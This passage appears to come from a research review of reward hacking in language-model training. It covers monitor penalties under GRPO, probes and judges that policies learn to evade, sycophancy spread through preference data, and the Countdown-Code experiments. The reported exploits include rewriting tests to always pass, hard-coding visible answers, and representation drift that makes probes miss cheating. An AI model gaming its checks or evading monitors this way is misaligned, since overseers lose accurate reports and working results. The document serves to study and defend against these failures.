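GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven fail honestly and one is an exploit. The exploit's advantage is +2.65 if the monitor misses it and −2.65 if the monitor catches it, whether the penalty $F$ is 0.1 or 100. On tasks like this, the updates discourage the exploit overall only if the monitor catches more than half of such attempts, however large the penalty. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the one-over-q rule still holds there.

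A penalty in training also has no effect until the policy tries the exploit and the monitor catches it, whereas a fine can deter people who have never offended, because they know about it.

Each update also treats missed and caught exploits separately. If the monitor catches two of the three exploits in the usual group of eight, with $F$ at 0.6, the missed exploit gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as an honest pass, and the caught ones get −1.28 each. If all three exploits look alike, the two penalties outweigh the one reward and the policy cheats less. But if the monitor always misses a particular kind of exploit, the update makes that kind more common, and $q$ falls.

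*Checking the Checkers* makes the same distinction for automatic graders in general. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) is a review of grader errors, and it explains that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how much of GRPO's learning signal survives. The average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of incorrect ones by

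$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

where $\delta_{FP}$ is the share of incorrect attempts that earn the reward, $\delta_{FN}$ is the share of correct attempts that don't, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing useful. If it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

In the group of eight, three of the six incorrect attempts earn the reward, so $J$ is 0.5. A monitor that zeroes half of the exploits and wrongly zeroes a tenth of the honest passes would raise $J$ to 0.65. But exploiting can still be the better strategy when $J$ is positive. With this monitor, an exploit earns 0.5 on average, while an honest attempt earns 0.36 because only two in five succeed. A policy can learn to use the exploit every time, even on hard problems where its honest attempts often fail.

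In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent whose reward required it to pass the tests without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the monitor, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's catch rate $q$ fell to nearly zero. They suggest that developers may do better to leave the reasoning out of the reward and accept a somewhat less capable model, so that the monitor stays informative. In Countdown-Code, another testbed for reward hacking, penalties also taught a policy to use exploits that went undetected.

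### Random errors against learnable ones

In their November 2026 experiments, Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of real monitor in the coding environment. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The other was a language model, Qwen3 235B, that judged each response. The researchers compared these with simulated monitors, made by flipping true labels at random until accuracy fell to 90, 70 or 50 percent. They ran each setup ten times, as before.

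Most runs with a real monitor and an ordinary penalty still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy suppressed exploits and preserved problem-solving ability as well as real monitors or better, even when the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn from them.

Wong and colleagues also compare the expected rewards under the 90 percent monitor. A program that compiles and passes gets 3.5 points, and a flag deducts 3.0. Honest attempts solved the problem about 35 percent of the time when exploits began to take over.

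| Strategy | Before deductions | Expected deduction | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 3.5 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Try honestly | 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 | 1.25 |

The figure for honest attempts assumes that the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of all of them. Wong and colleagues say the false flags fall on correct attempts, which would make the figure about 1.45, but honesty scores higher than exploiting either way. The two strategies score equally when the monitor is 82.5 percent accurate. With a 70 percent monitor, an exploit should earn 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65, so this monitor's results can't have come from making honesty the higher-scoring strategy, which makes the failure of the real monitors more striking.

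A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would supervise training. On a fixed set of responses, Qwen3 235B was right about 86 percent of the time and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, about 85 percent. After training, policies supervised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while those supervised by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 percent. Letting the judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

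Policies that learned to evade one judge also evaded others. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 points, and three judges not used in training those policies lost between 30 and 34 points on the same responses. A developer who reserves a second judge for audits therefore can't assume that it will catch what the first one misses. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate.

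### How hard to press

Wong and colleagues measured evasion of the probe by running the same responses through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. If the trained model gets a lower, less suspicious score for identical text, its internal representations have moved away from what the probe detects, which they call *representation drift*. The change in score averaged −0.24 under the ordinary probe penalty.

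They then varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold, and whether the deduction was fixed or proportional to the score. Setups in which the monitor accounted for more of the early reward had fewer runs that ended in exploits or useless answers, with a correlation of −0.65. Small or infrequent penalties had no effect, and the policy learned the exploit without needing to evade the monitor. Stronger pressure from probes was also associated with more drift, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.24. Many runs in the strongest setup collapsed into wrong answers, but only 12 of the 670 runs in the whole study did so.

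Screening completely stopped representation drift under the probe. This makes sense because screening removes flagged attempts from the comparison, so the policy gets no signal that a less suspicious version would have scored higher. Reward hacking continued because the probe already missed some exploits before training, and screening leaves those in the update with their full reward. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

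A probe trained on exploits from the same environment did better. Wong and colleagues collected examples from three earlier runs and repeated those runs with the new probe. None of the repeats ended in reward hacking or showed drift. In seven runs with a different data order, the probe still suppressed exploits, but drift averaged −0.32, which a developer watching only the outputs would not have noticed.

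Easier problems reduced exploitation with and without a monitor. The policy could initially solve 20 percent of the hard set, 38 percent of the medium set and 49 percent of the easy set. On the easy set, exploits took over in fewer runs and about 70 steps later. Doubling the easy runs to 800 steps hardly changed the results, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the exploits. The deterrence formula predicts such an effect. With $q$ at 0.5, raising $h$ from 0.2 to 0.49 lowers the required extra penalty from 0.6 to 0.02.

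Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, used easier tasks, and either chose a more capable judge or switched from penalties to screening with the probe.

In the medical environment, the policy answered patients' questions, and half of the patients suggested a wrong diagnosis. A response that matched a physician's answer earned a reward of 1, while one that agreed with the patient's mistake earned 0.5. The original probe penalty did not reduce this sycophancy. The improved version cut it by 22.4 points but lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 points, and the improved judge cut it by 23.2 points without lowering accuracy. Both brought sycophancy down to about the level seen in training without the loophole.

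The other environment asked for short biographies and gave double weight to the number of factual claims. Without a monitor, the policy learned to invent facts, and the share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23 to 11 percent. The improved judge reduced such responses by 86.2 points and raised the confirmed share to 32 percent. The improved probe reduced them by only 9 points because it caught about 30 percent of the exploits that emerged in training. Easier tasks and screening slightly weakened the probe's effect in this environment.

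These results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, in environments whose loopholes the researchers already knew. They support using a sensitive monitor and easier tasks, but larger models may evade monitors in ways this one did not.

### What a false flag costs

False flags reduce the reward for honest work, so they also raise the penalty a developer needs. If the monitor flags a share $e$ of honest attempts, and these also score $-F$, the condition becomes

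$$F > \frac{(1-q)R - (1-e)h}{q - e}$$

provided that $q$ is larger than $e$. With $e$ at 0.1, the first example needs a penalty above 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the monitor flags honest attempts as often as exploits, a bigger penalty does nothing to favour honesty.

Lowering the monitor's threshold usually catches more exploits but also flags more honest work. The table applies the formula to three thresholds for Wong and colleagues' coding probe, again with $R = 1$ and $h = 0.2$. The rates come from a test before training.

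| Threshold | Exploits caught | Other responses flagged | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13% | 0.8% | 5.5 |
| Medium | 51% | 9.6% | 0.75 |
| Low | 88% | 39.7% | About 0 |

The low threshold looks best by this measure, and Wong and colleagues recommend monitors that catch many exploits even if they raise many false alarms. But the formula only compares the rewards of the strategies, and leaves out what the policy fails to learn when the monitor cancels or penalises two-fifths of its honest work.

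The harm from false flags depends heavily on the remedy. The improved probe in the medical environment caught 75 percent of sycophantic answers in testing, up from 18 percent, but it also flagged 48 percent of non-sycophantic answers. The remedy was screening, so false flags only reduced the number of examples the policy learned from, and it lost little accuracy. A penalty at the same threshold would have pushed the policy away from nearly half of its acceptable answers.

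False flags can also train a policy that never cheats to evade the monitor. In one coding run with a low threshold and a penalty, the probe flagged about 60 percent of responses at the start, and every flag was false. The penalty suppressed exploits completely, but over 400 steps the policy's representations drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe became more accurate on that run's honest responses. But when Wong and colleagues tested it on known exploits, its catch rate had fallen from 89 to 48 percent, so it would have missed about half the exploits if the policy had started cheating later.

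### Standards of proof and innocent owners

In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. Courts account for this risk partly by demanding stronger evidence for harsher measures. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil recovery requires only that unlawful conduct is more likely than not.

Training would also benefit from requiring stronger evidence for more severe responses. Screening does little harm when the monitor is wrong, so a weak suspicion can justify it. Zeroing an attempt's reward needs better evidence, because if the attempt was correct, the policy becomes less likely to repeat good work. A punitive penalty needs the strongest evidence.

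Whether the evidence meets such a standard depends on how common exploits are as well as on the monitor's score. With the coding probe at its low threshold, if 1 percent of attempts are exploits, only about 2 percent of flagged attempts are exploits. If half of all attempts are exploits, 69 percent of flagged attempts are. The same flag would pass the civil test late in a run where exploits have become common, but fall far short of it at the start. A developer could estimate the exploit rate by checking a random sample of attempts by hand, and reserve penalties for periods when most flags are correct.

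Forfeiture law also protects people whose property someone else used in a crime. Since 2000, US federal law has generally let owners keep such property if they prove that they didn't know about the illegal use, or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they knew.

An agent can be similarly innocent. It might run a test script that an earlier agent had disabled, see every test pass, and submit a broken program in good faith. A penalty would discourage ordinary, reasonable work. But unlike an innocent owner who keeps a car, the agent should have its reward set to zero, because the reward would reinforce a program that doesn't work.

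### Letting agents appeal

Courts also correct mistakes through appeals, but an appeal after a training update comes too late because the policy has already changed. A developer can hold disputed attempts back until someone has reviewed them, but by then the attempts come from an outdated version of the policy.

The right of appeal proposed in August 2026 would move the review earlier by letting the agent object during the task. The agent could report that the task is impossible or the grader is broken, or ask the one precise question it needs answered to continue. The verifier that rules on appeals would pass hard cases to more expensive verifiers, and finally to a human. If the appeal succeeded, the developer would restart the task instead of scoring it as a failure.

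Training would score the agent's stated probability of success, $p$, with a rule such as the Brier score, which gives a penalty of $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Exaggerating the chance of success raises the expected penalty. If the real chance is 30 percent, an agent that claims 90 percent has an expected penalty of 0.57, compared with 0.21 if it claims 30 percent.

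The scheme would be most useful on impossible tasks, where honest work earns no reward. A successful appeal on such a task also shows that any attempt in the group that passed used an exploit, even if the monitor missed it, because no honest attempt could have passed. The developer should then withdraw the whole group's rewards, since restarting only the attempt that appealed would still leave the exploits credited.

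But accurate probabilities don't ensure that agents appeal at the right times. An agent that files a hopeless appeal and gives it a 1 percent chance of success will almost always receive only a tiny penalty. If the developer rewards accuracy, agents can earn reward by filing appeals they know will fail. If the score only penalises inaccuracy, never appealing is safest. The proposal tries to correct this bias against appealing by forcing appeals at random moments and by planting tasks that the developer knows to be impossible. An agent would lose reward if it gave a forced appeal a high chance of success but hadn't appealed on its own. But agents might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those.

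The verifier can also be wrong. Because the Brier score rewards an agent for predicting the verifier's ruling, the agent could learn to write persuasive appeals instead of true ones. One suggested safeguard is to have a judge assess the task before reading the agent's argument, and a second judge compare that assessment with one made afterwards. Training an agent to predict rulings may also teach it where the verifiers are weak, even if the developer keeps the appeal's score separate from the task's reward, because both change the same parameters. No one has published a test of the full scheme, so its effect on exploits is unknown.

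## Tainted comparisons in preference data and reward models

Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, and any comparison can introduce an exploit. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot falsely claims in answer A that two of them do, and admits in answer B that none does. A rater who can't see the specifications prefers A because it seems more helpful. This example comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where a model trained on immediate ratings made the false claim.

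### From one comparison to every later score

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a predicted choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the rater chose A, the comparison pushes the gap $r_A - r_B$ upward with a strength of

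$$1 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

If the reward model scores A and B equally, the push toward A is 0.5. If it has already learned from other comparisons to score B two points higher, the push is 0.88. A tainted comparison therefore pushes harder when the reward model had correctly scored B higher.

Raising A's score also tends to raise the scores of answers that resemble A, such as those that make confident claims or give welcome news, because the reward model computes every score with the same parameters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a preference label records which answer won but not why.

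Training a policy on the scores then magnifies small errors. Suppose that in 100 pairs the two answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 60 times. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the flattering answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. In the form given in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of flattering by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the term that keeps the policy close to the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that flattered half the time before this training would do so 98 percent of the time afterward.

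Reward models in public use have gaps of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using prompts that contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, the experimenters scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the answers that agreed averaged a higher score.

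Asking several raters doesn't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that agreement checks won't remove. A second rater without the television's specifications would probably choose A too.

### Dropping or reversing the label

A developer who finds the television comparison can repair it in four ways. The table covers the case where the reward model currently gives A and B equal scores.

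| Repair | Effect on the fit | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None | Someone can identify the tainted pairs | The rater's view of everything else in the answers |
| Reverse the label | Push of 0.5 toward B | B is the better answer | The same, and it adds an error if A was better anyway |
| Judge again with the exploit disclosed | Push of 0.5 toward the new winner | Someone knows the exploit, and the rater can allow for it | The record of what fooled the first rater, unless the developer keeps it |
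| Keep the label and penalize the feature | Push of 0.5 toward A, then a deduction from every answer with a false claim | A judge can spot the feature in new answers, and the deduction is the right size | Legitimate uses of the feature, if the judge can't tell them apart |

Reversing suspect labels can work better than dropping them when most of them are wrong. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the two on OLMo 2, an open model that had learned to comply with dangerous requests if they came with harmless formatting instructions. Its developers had used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself, without a separate reward model. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the training pairs by their likely contribution to the behaviour, then retrained the model with the top 30,000 either removed or reversed. According to Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*,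 removal cut the behaviour by 63 percent and reversal by 78 percent.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also improved a reward model by reversing labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they collected 40 million comparisons and discarded 14 million as unreliable. Their largest reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks without the discarded pairs, and 88.6 when they added some of those pairs back with the labels reversed. However, they reversed only pairs where the new label agreed with human preferences, and they were correcting bad labels in general, not just exploits.

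Reversing the label on every pair that a filter rejects is much riskier. *PADMÉ* (2026) tested two filters on 150 pairs of agent trajectories with machine-made labels, and three people judged each pair. The filters raised the share of labels that matched the human majority from 73.3 to 84.6 percent by rejecting 46 pairs, 22 of which had correct labels. Reversing all 46 labels would have corrected 24 and spoiled 22, leaving the dataset barely more accurate than before.

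Both repairs also require the developer to find the tainted pairs. *Influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions, can help. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reversed the labels on 6.56 percent of a dataset to favour long answers, or 4.17 percent to favour sycophantic ones. Influence functions detected the reversed labels better than every other method tested.

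But sometimes there are no particular pairs to find. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO. Nearly half of the training pairs followed a rule that always preferred an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model to one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic in the same test, and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic by learning from that difference.

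Yet the pairs themselves look harmless. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 percent of the winning answers and 6.4 percent of the losing ones. Removing 60,000 pairs hardly changed the sycophancy. Reversing the labels in the rule-based half cut it from 35 percent to 0.6 percent, but this also trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy instead. That seems the better fix, since the fault lies in how the developers produced the dataset.

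Even clean comparisons may leave much of the sycophancy in place. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. On every benchmark, the models were already at least 92 percent as sycophantic before preference training as after it. For OLMo 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Some of the difference from Blank and colleagues' result comes from the test, which used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues used a single short challenge. Preference training may have more effect on how easily a model gives in than on whether it eventually gives in under repeated pressure.

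### Reopening the judgment

The third repair is to have the rater choose again with better information. In the television example, the developer could disclose the specifications or let the rater find out what happens after the purchase.

Liang and colleagues used the second approach. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a language model then simulates the result, such as the shopper discovering that a television lacks 8K resolution. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two conversations only after this step. The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

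They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Utility | Buyers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
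| Judgments after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to revisit them. However, the method can still miss a chatbot that falsely denies that a product has some feature, because people who bought nothing learned nothing further.

Better information also improved human labels in the Skywork project. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had search engines, other AI models and detailed guidelines, their labels raised it by 3.2 points. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges with access to the correct answer resisted reward hacking better than those that relied on model-written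 answers, though programs that verify the answer did best.

Courts treat a judgment obtained by fraud similarly. In US federal courts, the losing party can ask for relief from a judgment because the other side lied, normally within a year. If the court agrees, it sets the judgment aside and reopens the dispute, which the party that lied may still win on honest evidence.

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Highland Financial Partners* (2013), the English Court of Appeal explained that the fraud must have been an operative cause of the original decision, but that the party seeking relief doesn't have to show that an honest trial would have ended differently. By the same reasoning, a developer needs to establish only that the false claim about 8K resolution influenced the rater. Whether answer B deserves to win is a matter for the second judgment, since B might be truthful but rude, or leave out the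 prices.

Sometimes a court does restore the other side's victory. In *Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire* (1944), a company's representatives had secretly written an article praising its glass-making process and published it under a union president's name. An appeals court quoted the article when it ruled for the company. The US Supreme Court cancelled that ruling and reinstated the trial court's decision against the company. Similarly, if a developer already has an untainted verdict on a comparison, such as a check of the product's specifications, it can reasonably reverse the label without judging the comparison again.

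Courts limit these challenges partly because people need to rely on settled judgments. A developer has no such reason to keep a bad label, so the comparison with courts is weaker on this point. If the reward model has already learned from the label, the developer has to refit the model as well as correct the label. Even then, policies trained on the old scores keep what they learned.

### Penalizing the feature

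The fourth repair leaves the comparison unchanged and corrects the reward. If the reward model scores A 0.41 points higher than B and the developer deducts 0.5 from A for a false claim, B leads by 0.09. The rater's other preferences still affect the reward.

A policy penalized for one feature that the reward model overvalues may switch to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the Skywork reward models and deducted points for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the length penalty caused neither change. One possible reason is that a short answer has less room for doubts and qualifications.

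They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a penalty that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. To tell the two apart, a developer has to train a policy, or at least select responses, with the corrected reward and then measure features other than the one penalized. They reviewed 30 remedies, none of which was published with enough evidence of this kind.

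Dynalize, a method published in October 2026, responds to this problem by adding penalties as new exploits appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use the reward

$$R = S - 0.5\,n$$

where $S$ is the reward model's score for a response, and $n$ is the number of penalized behaviours that a judge finds in it. The list of penalized behaviours changes during training.

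1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits in those with a positive advantage, since training discourages the others already.
2. It describes each habit as a rule that a judge can check on one response. The rule needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second pass rejects duplicates. At most one new rule takes effect each time.
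3. A smaller model checks every training response against the whole list.
4. A rule lapses when the policy no longer triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counseling conversations, and separately on short stories. They used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality, and the table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone.

| Task and benchmark scale | Training reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
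|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling (1–6) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (0–100) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. About 60 percent of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Language models also graded the benchmarks, and the main grader, GLM 5.2, had also written the penalties. That overlap could have favoured Dynalize, but two other graders found similar or larger gains on the counseling conversations.

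Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counseling reward model. They paired high-scoring responses that triggered no penalty with responses that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such comparisons to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the original (78.6 percent compared with 78.5). A policy trained on it still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits, so correcting known faults in the comparisons evidently didn't prevent new exploits. Dynalize again outperformed training on the reward model alone, but it can't prevent new exploits either, since it acts only after an exploit has appeared in several responses.

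### When raters mean it

A rater who hasn't been deceived may know that an answer is padded and like the extra detail, or may want sympathy more than advice. Designers who call this an exploit are disagreeing with the rater. That alone doesn't justify excluding the comparison, just as courts don't reopen a judgment merely because someone dislikes it.

Raters are sometimes right to prefer the more agreeable answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A developer who dropped every comparison won by the more agreeable answer would discard many sound judgments.

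Designers can test whether a judgment was tainted by telling raters about the feature or its consequences. If the raters change their minds, as the shoppers did, the first judgment was tainted. Otherwise, the label accurately records what they want. Designers may still have good reasons to overrule it, for instance because constant flattery could harm users over time, but they should do so through an explicit penalty, since reversing the label would falsely record that the rater preferred the other answer.

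*From Constitutions to Control* shows one way to make such a decision visible. Its reward model gives each named behaviour a separate weight. An AI judge supplied the preferences, following a constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was still positive. The paper proposes forbidding positive weights for behaviours that the designers consider undesirable, and otherwise fitting the weights to the data.

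In other cases, the rater's preference and the designers' objection are both justified. A rater who prefers a counseling reply that begins with "Okay" has made no mistake, because the opening is harmless in one reply. It becomes a fault only when most replies begin that way, and correcting a single comparison cannot fix that.

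## Filtering trajectories that a model generates for training

Rejection sampling fine-tunes a model on attempts that passed a grader. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard method for training agents. The method also keeps attempts that passed through exploits, and it can greatly increase their share of the data.

Suppose a share $h$ of all attempts pass honestly and a share $x$ pass through an exploit. After filtering, exploits make up

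$$\frac{x}{x+h}$$

of the dataset. If a model exploits the grader on 1 percent of attempts and solves 60 percent honestly, exploits are 1.6 percent of what the developer keeps. On hard tasks where it solves only 2 percent honestly, the same habit produces a dataset that is one-third exploits.

An early version of this pipeline shows how closely it resembles reinforcement learning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to a right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. They point out that this approximates a policy gradient:

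$$\nabla J = E\big[K(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big]$$

Here $K(\tau)$ is 1 if the filter keeps attempt $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $J$ is the share of attempts that the filter keeps. If the filter also removes every exploit, $J$ becomes the share of honest passes, which is the objective of zeroing. So dropping exploits from a fine-tuning dataset avoids the weakness of screening in GRPO, at least when a model trains on its own fresh attempts.

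Some pipelines filter trajectories with the same grader that supplied the reward during reinforcement learning, though a different grader might catch exploits that the first one missed. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes sampling answers from a policy after reinforcement learning and keeping those that the same reward marks as correct. A fresh model is trained on these answers and then begins the next stage of reinforcement learning. If the first policy had learned to exploit the reward, answers that used the exploit would pass the filter. The developers also favour questions on which the sampled answers agree, but a policy that used the same exploit every time would pass that check too.

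Developers can also filter individual steps. Slinko and colleagues had a language model label each step in a set of software repairs, then trained a student model on them. The steps labeled harmful stayed in the context, but the student was not trained to imitate them. This method could exclude a deleted test while keeping the sound repairs around it. However, "harmful" meant a detour such as a wrong edit, not an exploit, and the labeling model found only 28 percent of the steps that people had labeled harmful. It flagged 4.1 percent of the steps in passing attempts. Excluding the flagged steps in failed attempts from imitation helped the student, but excluding those in passing attempts as well lowered its success rate from 32.2 to 29.4 percent.

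### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a few exploits get through an ordinary filter. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files and returns edited versions of both. The file `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and `test.py` checks the answer.

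The model can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, which a short program can verify exactly. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as an exploit if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 percent of these (fewer than 200) were exploits. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, for instance by making the test return `True`. They fine-tuned smaller models on the kept attempts, then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, using the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

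Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the models still exploited the test on almost no puzzles, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. But during reinforcement learning, several models that had previously not exploited the test came to rely mainly on exploits. The exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation, and both models solved fewer puzzles honestly as their exploit rates rose.

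Some models were less affected. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test it.

To see whether the smaller models had simply encountered too few exploits, they built datasets of 2,000 attempts and replaced honest attempts with exploits. The table shows approximate exploit rates after reinforcement learning.

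| Model | 5% exploits in the data | 10% or 20% exploits in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, exploits took over later with 5 percent contamination than with 10 or 20. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of exploits matters, not just their number. The fixed-size test can't establish this by itself, because the number rises with the proportion, from 100 to 400. Comparing it with the first experiment gives some support, since Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 percent after seeing nearly 200 exploits among 15,599 attempts but reached about 80 percent after seeing 100 among 2,000. However, the model also saw more honest work in the first experiment, which may have protected it.

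Contamination is one of several influences on when exploits take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and found that a model with a higher initial exploit rate could take longer to reach the point where half its attempts were exploits. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse, as did sampling more attempts per problem. A developer therefore can't infer from a low exploit rate after fine-tuning that the next stage will be safe.

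Models that learned to exploit the tests in Countdown-Code also did so on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave them HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used a judge model to identify exploits among the solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of exploits among these solutions rose from 3 percent before any of the training to 38 percent after reinforcement learning. This model had rewritten the test in the Countdown-Code puzzles, but on HumanEval the trained models hard-coded the visible answers. They seem to have learned a general tendency to satisfy the tests, along with one way of doing it.

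### Cleaning the data or changing the later training

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one, they removed every exploit from the dataset before fine-tuning. In the others, they left the exploits in and changed the reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Exploits | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove exploits before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest |
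| Deduct 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from an exploit's reward | Below 20%, and lower with larger deductions | Recovered and kept improving |
| Tell the model not to modify the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Give a stricter warning against any tricks | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Describe the loophole in training, then remove the description for testing | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The clean dataset is also the best evidence that the exploits caused the damage. The model still learned from more than 15,000 of o4-mini's attempts and then went through the same reinforcement learning, but exploits never became common.

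Halving the reward for an exploit made almost no difference in the HackTrace experiments, where honest success was rare. The deductions probably worked better here because the puzzles are easier. If half of a group passes honestly for 1 point each and the other half exploits the test for 0.75 points each, the mean is 0.875, and the update discourages the exploits because they score below it. Penalties also reduced exploitation on HumanEval, from 38 to 15 percent.

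The last remedy in the table, *inoculation prompting*, gave the model explicit permission to use the loophole during training. It did so on nearly every attempt, but almost stopped once the permission was gone. This suggests that it had tied the exploit to the instruction, though at some cost to its ability to solve puzzles. (Researchers have also tested gradient routing on Countdown-Code.)

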